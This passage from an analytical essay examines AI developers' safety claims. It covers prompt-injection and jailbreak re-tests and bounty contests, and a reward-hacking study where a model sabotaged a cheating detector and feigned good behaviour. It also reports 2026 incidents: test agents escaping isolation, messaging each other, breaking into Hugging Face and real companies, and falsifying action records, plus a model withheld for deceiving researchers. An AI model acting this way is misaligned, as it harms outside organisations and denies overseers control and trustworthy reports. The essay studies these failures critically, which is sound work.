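The MELON defence relied partly on attackers not knowing a hidden instruction. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those who knew its design succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Secrecy helped somewhat but was far from enough to make the defence work, as Kerckhoffs and Shannon would have expected.

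Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the contestants together succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A developer who had tested with only the automated attack would have overestimated some of these defences.

Of the 34 defences in the three studies, only two performed as their designers had claimed. The other 32 make up 94 per cent of the sample, but the failure rate among all trusted defences may differ, because the re-testers chose which defences to test in the second and third studies. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies, so the results partly reflect what a few exceptionally skilled attackers can do. The studies also had no comparison group of defences that their designers doubted, since researchers seldom publish these. The results therefore show that designers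 of faulty defences are very often confident, but not whether designers of sound ones are confident more often.

The people who designed these defences chose their own tests, and many chose easy ones without realising it. This makes it harder to separate a developer's confidence from its test results. An outsider who relies on those results is still relying partly on the designer's judgement of what an attacker might do.

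The attackers in these studies were people, or programs that people had directed at a particular defence. A training process is not trying to get past anything, as Pope argued, so the results are poor evidence of how often training gives models bad goals. The studies also don't cover models that do something unintended when nobody is attacking them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Most of the 12 defences were research prototypes. One exception was Model Armor, a commercial Google filter, which attacks got past more than 90 per cent of the time. But companies often combine several safeguards, watch for suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they find them, so a re-test of one defence may understate how well a whole product is protected.

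Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one of its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes additional models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

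The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. These jailbreaks are especially dangerous because a beginner trying to make a weapon would need many reliable answers.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak of an early version of the defence. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

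In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It published the result and paid the four a total of $55,000.

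This was less of a reversal than it may seem. If every hour of effort has the same chance of success, finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is consistent with a rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours. At that rate, people would find about two in 3,700 hours. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but finding none in the first test was not good evidence that none existed. Anthropic had also warned when the challenge opened that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

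The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could fix a real product as soon as it noticed an attack.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how later versions performed against paid attackers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

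| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Second | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the previous generation took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one for the second version took 100 hours. The production version also needed only about 3.5 per cent as much extra computing as the previous generation, and refused about one real request in 2,000. This matters because Christiano had warned that developers might not use a safety method that was too burdensome.

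The zeros in the table depend on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks of the third version, though with substantial effort and automated tools. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about the zero for the production version too. That version had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce between three and four on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The classifiers have probably improved, but this comparison doesn't firmly establish it.

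In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced a new attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes it as probably the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also succeeded against a filter protecting OpenAI's GPT-5. Thousands of hours of human attacks had been evidence that the classifiers could resist manual attacks, but much weaker evidence that they could resist an automated search.

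Anthropic found many of these weaknesses by paying outsiders to attack its system in tests, where it could learn from them safely. Readers of MIRI's dialogue had proposed much the same for Topaz's drones.

### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues let their attackers use as much computing power as they liked, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. By this standard, a defence has failed whether it delays an expert for ten minutes or a month, a difference that could matter a great deal to a company or a government.

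The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. But it also compares the effort needed to get forbidden answers about biological weapons from two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes and an already public jailbreak for the first model, but had to spend more than seven hours and invent a new jailbreak for the second.

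This is roughly a fortyfold increase. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the cost of the attack rises from about $33 to $1,400. That would stop many casual users, especially as the institute expects a beginner to take far longer than an expert, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. The improvement is real even though both models eventually failed, because anyone who could look up a known jailbreak could break the first model.

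Progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) compared a jailbreak for biological misuse that took five hours with one for other harmful content that took ten minutes. A developer's success in one area is therefore a poor guide to its safeguards in another. Models that anyone can download are even harder to protect, because users can remove the safeguards.

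More capable models were not reliably harder to attack either. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into building and testing them. If so, a developer's concern helps mainly when it changes what the company does, as with elspood's clients.

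The institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. As the cost of building a model with a given ability falls, more developers will be able to build one, and some of them will not protect it. Strong safeguards on today's leading models can still be worth having, even if experts can break them in a day. They can delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

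In April 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

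## 2016 to 2026: systems that did not do what their developers intended

A developer's confidence in its system can also prove wrong when nobody is attacking the system. Training a model requires assuming that a high score means the model is doing what the developer wanted. Testing requires other assumptions, such as that the test computers are not connected to the outside world. Since 2016, AI companies have described several such assumptions that turned out to be false. The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, and they have an interest in appearing careful but unlucky.

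### Scores that rewarded the wrong behaviour

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress around it. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

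Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as the developers intended. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it, though they warned that such remedies could have their own faults.

Human feedback contributed to the failure of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, according to VentureBeat (2025), but the new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week,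 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. None of the tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Like the training, the trial relied partly on users' ratings, so it was a poor check on the training because a flattering model would tend to do well in both.

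Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later admitted was "the wrong call". The testers' doubts were better evidence than the company's confidence. One case can't show how often that happens, but it suggests that outsiders would benefit from knowing what a developer's own sceptics think.

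The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's explanation reminded him of a good postmortem after a computer outage (Willison, 2025). The comparison supports the case for learning by trial. OpenAI recognised the problem within days, restored the old model in about 24 hours and began adding tests for flattery. OpenAI had the advantage that users could see the fault and complain about it.

Users are less likely to notice a model cheating in its training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as ending a test early so that it reports success. They then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude, choosing ones they knew it could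 cheat on.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of deception and of willingness to help criminals, though nobody had trained it to deceive people or help criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, in half of its responses its reasoning involved pretending to be better behaved than it was.

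Further training on conversations made the model behave well in ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chats would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It kept cheating, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being harmful in general. A developer who relied on good intentions would be more likely to forbid cheating, which might make matters worse if the model cheated anyway.

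The study shows that developers can't safely assume a model that learns to cheat on programming tests will misbehave only on those tests. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers supplied the descriptions of cheating and picked vulnerable tasks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents on a difficult test called ExploitGym, without some of the safeguards it uses in public products, so that they would show their full ability. The test computers had no direct internet access, but agents could fetch the software they needed through a shared internal service that could reach the internet.

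OpenAI assumed that the agents could not use this service to reach the internet or contact each other. It also relied on the agents to stop when they could not do a task properly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested its isolated environment before relying on it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the company had set its controls according to its "understanding of the threat at the time".

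All these assumptions proved false. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Those 198 tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many agents looked for another way to pass instead of stopping. They found previously unknown faults in the shared service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

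Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

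The messages made the failure of isolation much more serious. Suppose that each agent working alone has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out. Among 30,000 isolated agents, three would escape on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one escape. If the agents can pass messages, one agent's discovery is enough for all of them to escape. These figures are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents. Pope's point that a training process does not seek out rare failures is less reassuring once trained agents can search for failures themselves and share the results.

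OpenAI found that an earlier training run had also encouraged some of this behaviour. The run had rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools, and they had done so increasingly often. The company traced this to the same general problem as its racing boat. Some agents, however, did not join the attack and left after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

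OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. Agents started leaving notes for each other on 12 May, during training, and had reached the internet by 26 May. One OpenAI team saw some of this around that time. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to agents that were passing messages during an ExploitGym test, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing some signs and failing to act on others.

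On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI's engineers closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another route and started a new message board. Closing the known routes was ordinary paranoia, since the engineers still depended on the shared service to contain the agents. After the break-in, OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from the test computers for a time. It also removed the service from that environment, so safety there no longer depended on the service having no faults.

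Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI investigated only after another alarm on 19 July, and then realised that its agents were probably the intruders. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the model was over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

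The independent investigation supports the main facts about the agents, but it had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of them with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

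### Test computers with an unexpected internet connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic had hired Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, to provide exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Claude actually did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed.

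Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found all three cases, the earliest of which dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

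There were six such runs in 141,006, so an engineer who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Occasional checks would therefore probably have left Anthropic just as confident as before. Testing the connection before the exercises began would have been much more reliable, and Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have done this more carefully.

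The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and continued after noting in its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had written that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An experimental model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised that the company was real. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this was the newest of the three models, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

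Other companies soon reported similar cases from tests run by Irregular. Willison (2026), who has collected accounts of these accidents on his blog, covers all four developers.

| Developer | Outside organisations affected | How the public learned of it | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure |
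| OpenAI | One website | OpenAI announced it in early August | Irregular misconfigured the test, and the model took a real website for part of it |
| Meta | One | Meta confirmed a news report on 5 August | Irregular misconfigured the test |
| Google | Three | Google confirmed a news report on 18 September | The model stopped after realising that the companies were real |

Google's cases dated from May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July and said in September that it had fixed all the faults it knew about. Google said it had not needed to announce the cases, because its safety measures had worked as intended. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said the model had believed the websites were part of the test. According to Eastern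 Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google did not regard the model's behaviour as misalignment and had informed the three companies. But the model stopped only after it had got into their systems, so although one safety measure worked, the one meant to keep the model off the internet had failed.

In the OpenAI and Google cases, and in one of Anthropic's, a fictional company happened to have the same name as a real one. Four developers had relied on the same testing firm, and their confidence proved misplaced for much the same reason. Their assurances were therefore not four independent pieces of evidence.

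The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident during its own purpose-built tests between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Willison recounts that it found 19 instances of unauthorised action in 122 attempts at two exercises. Some of these actions were aimed at real people. The actions failed, and the institute knew of no harm. Willison thought the result "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking.

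### Unexamined assumptions or ordinary mistakes

People who favour the security mindset argument can point out that every developer had relied on something it had not adequately checked. Anthropic accepts that testing a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. Once the connection was open, little besides the model's own judgement prevented harm. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that companies need several independent controls.

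Others see more familiar mistakes. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, wrote that the details of Google's case pointed to human error. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance that security teams in every industry know well. OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents all at once. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that better monitoring, tighter controls and further work on alignment could overcome this type of risk.

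Ordinary error explains the Irregular cases better than it explains OpenAI's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's and Meta's models, which had an open connection, from OpenAI's agents, which used an unknown fault to make one. An engineer could have prevented the Irregular cases by checking the settings, but OpenAI's engineers could not have found an undiscovered fault that way. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that OpenAI considered the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security.

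The argument applies even to the Irregular cases, where the mistake was an ordinary one. Engineers misconfigure networks all the time, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule allowed it. A single wrong setting led to break-ins because the tests depended on nobody making that mistake. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about which systems Claude could attack would probably have kept it off the internet. Such instructions take little effort to write, and they would have helped whether or not the network was set up correctly.

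The incidents also partly support the middle reading. The developers were probably sincere, since they ran these tests to find out how dangerous their models were. They felt sure enough of the isolation to switch off other safeguards, but outsiders could learn little from that confidence about whether the isolation worked. Nobody has published a count of the test environments that did hold, so the incidents don't show how often such confidence is wrong. They provide even less evidence about the strong reading, because these companies employ professional security staff.

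Supporters of learning by trial and error have good evidence that the companies could survive these mistakes. The known damage was limited, the developers changed their systems within weeks, OpenAI paused some of its training, and its announcement led Anthropic to find its own cases. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and an accident is presumably easier to correct than a determined attack.

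But learning by trial also requires people to notice failures. OpenAI's agents had been passing messages for nearly ten weeks before the company understood what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team examined contained small falsified parts. If later models falsified records more successfully, developers would lose some of the evidence they learn from. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

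Outsiders have continued to find cases that developers had not announced. In September 2026, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Three of them then reported that the company's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits, tried unsuccessfully to misuse one of its tools, and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Some of the edits appear to date from 12 May.

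Willison's collection also includes a breach involving Medicare. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said afterwards that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training immediately if a model used the internet improperly. On 9 October Anthropic described further activity by its own agents without naming the websites involved. The *New York Times*, citing two people who knew about the incidents, reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. The department did not process them.

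## 2015 to 2026: what developers promised and what they did

The security mindset argument assumes that developers sincerely want to avoid harm. Their sincerity could be useful to outsiders if it predicted their actions. A company that reliably gave up time or money for safety would deserve more trust than one that didn't, even if both were equally wrong about their safeguards. Outsiders can roughly check for this by comparing what a company promised with what it later did.

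### OpenAI's founding statement and Charter

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015 and announced that it would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). In the copy that Conn (2015) published as *OpenAI Announced*, the founders wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely", perhaps only because the original phrase was clumsy.

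Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission to its restructuring as a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version replaced several sentences with one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. These changes are weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because a company can drop a word and still spend more on safety.

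In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI later cited this clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. According to Euronews (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, although the Charter was still on its website that June.

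Outsiders would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken this promise, because the company itself would have decided which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to building AGI. It also left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the company's pledge to give this work "20% of the compute [computing power] we’ve secured to date".

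The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported in May, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never met the pledge and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team was using nowhere near the promised 20 per cent. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

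Because the pledge was fixed to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would shrink as a share of the company's work as the company grew, even if OpenAI honoured it in full. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and so had promised the team 20. If it used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, it would use 2,000 units over the four years, and the promised 20 would be 1 per cent of them. The pledge contained a number, as Coral would have wanted, but outsiders couldn't check it without knowing the timetable and seeing the accounts.

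Leike said publicly when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This agrees with the account of the unnamed sources, who may have grievances.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the pause as covering both development and deployment.

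Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

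The company also blamed slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, citing the research organisation RAND's view that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive gave a competitive reason, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

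Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the policy that it would probably be unable to meet some later requirements alone, and that it hoped governments would be cooperating by then. The pledge could have been honest and still have depended on a false assumption, as a safety story can. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic did keep an earlier promise in May 2025, when it activated the safeguards, including its Constitutional Classifiers, that its policy required for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. In the same month it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of users and not from theft by a few employees. Anthropic therefore kept a promise that it says it could afford and withdrew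 one that might have stopped its work, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

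### Two pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that concern affects what developers do. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* include the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

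On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software faults and incorrect settings that let them break out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had also barred internet access.

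OpenAI searched its own defences hard, which suggests that it cared about more than appearances. It was concerned enough to stop work twice. But the September escape came about three weeks after it had restarted its largest training run, so its first judgement that it could restart safely was wrong. The second restart has a better basis, because OpenAI had by then attacked its own environments.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites the *New York Times* as reporting that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet safety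 standards. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

That wording comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), about the 17 November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model Critical for hacking and, for the first time in a public release, High for its ability to speed up AI development. The company also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters.

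OpenAI lost several weeks of sales by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product. This makes the decision better evidence of concern about safety than a mission statement would be. But a purely commercial company might have done the same, because customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

Anthropic slowed down too, announcing at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, but the other two require agreement from competitors or governments.

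### Whether caution loses to speed

Coral claimed in 2017 that a careful team takes much longer than a careless one and so loses the race. Anthropic now makes a similar prediction in its policy, arguing that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its pledge because it expected to lose such a race.

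Yudkowsky and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same prediction. Yudkowsky thought an adequate project needed a two-year lead to have time to be careful. Anthropic concluded that a developer without a lead should keep going, because stopping would leave AI development to less responsible companies. That reasoning could be sound, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use it.

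The pauses of 2026 hardly test Coral's prediction, which was about years of caution. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and its main rival was slowing down at the same time. The pauses evidently did not ruin OpenAI. It still claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

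Longer pauses seem to depend on everyone agreeing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. They would slow or pause only if well-funded companies in several countries stopped together on terms that others could verify, and none promised to go first. Such a pause could fail even if every company were sincere. If five companies had to agree and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

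By early December 2026 OpenAI had ended both pauses and released the successor to the model it had withheld. Governments were beginning to introduce the common rules that the companies said were missing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the US government block dangerous models, and a White House deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors. A law that bound every American developer would weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, although it would not bind developers abroad.

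### The Safety Index

These cases are too few to show how often developers keep their word. They include four promises: OpenAI's offer to assist a rival and its computing pledge, and Anthropic's pledge to pause and its weapons safeguards. Developers clearly kept one of them. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of promises developers keep would run from about 1 to 81 per cent. But they were chosen in hindsight, and broken promises are more newsworthy than kept ones. The accounts of the pauses probably favour the developers, because they come mainly from the companies themselves.

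The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares companies more systematically. For its July 2026 Index, it used public documents and a survey to collect evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades.

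| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | No |
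| Mistral | F | F | D- | F | No |

The information-sharing grade partly reflects whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The risk-assessment grade covers tests a company has carried out, not its commitments. The same three companies lead on both, so companies that say they are more concerned also seem to test more.

But the Future of Life Institute's comparison favours companies that say more about safety. The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were true. The five companies that answered its survey also had the five highest overall scores, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have improved their scores, since one indicator rewards it. Another indicator rewards endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists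 agree that it is safe. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Professed concern was a poorer guide to whether the leading companies kept their commitments. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, leaders' reassuring statements differed from their business conduct and their positions on legislation. The Index concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the pauses or the withheld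 model.

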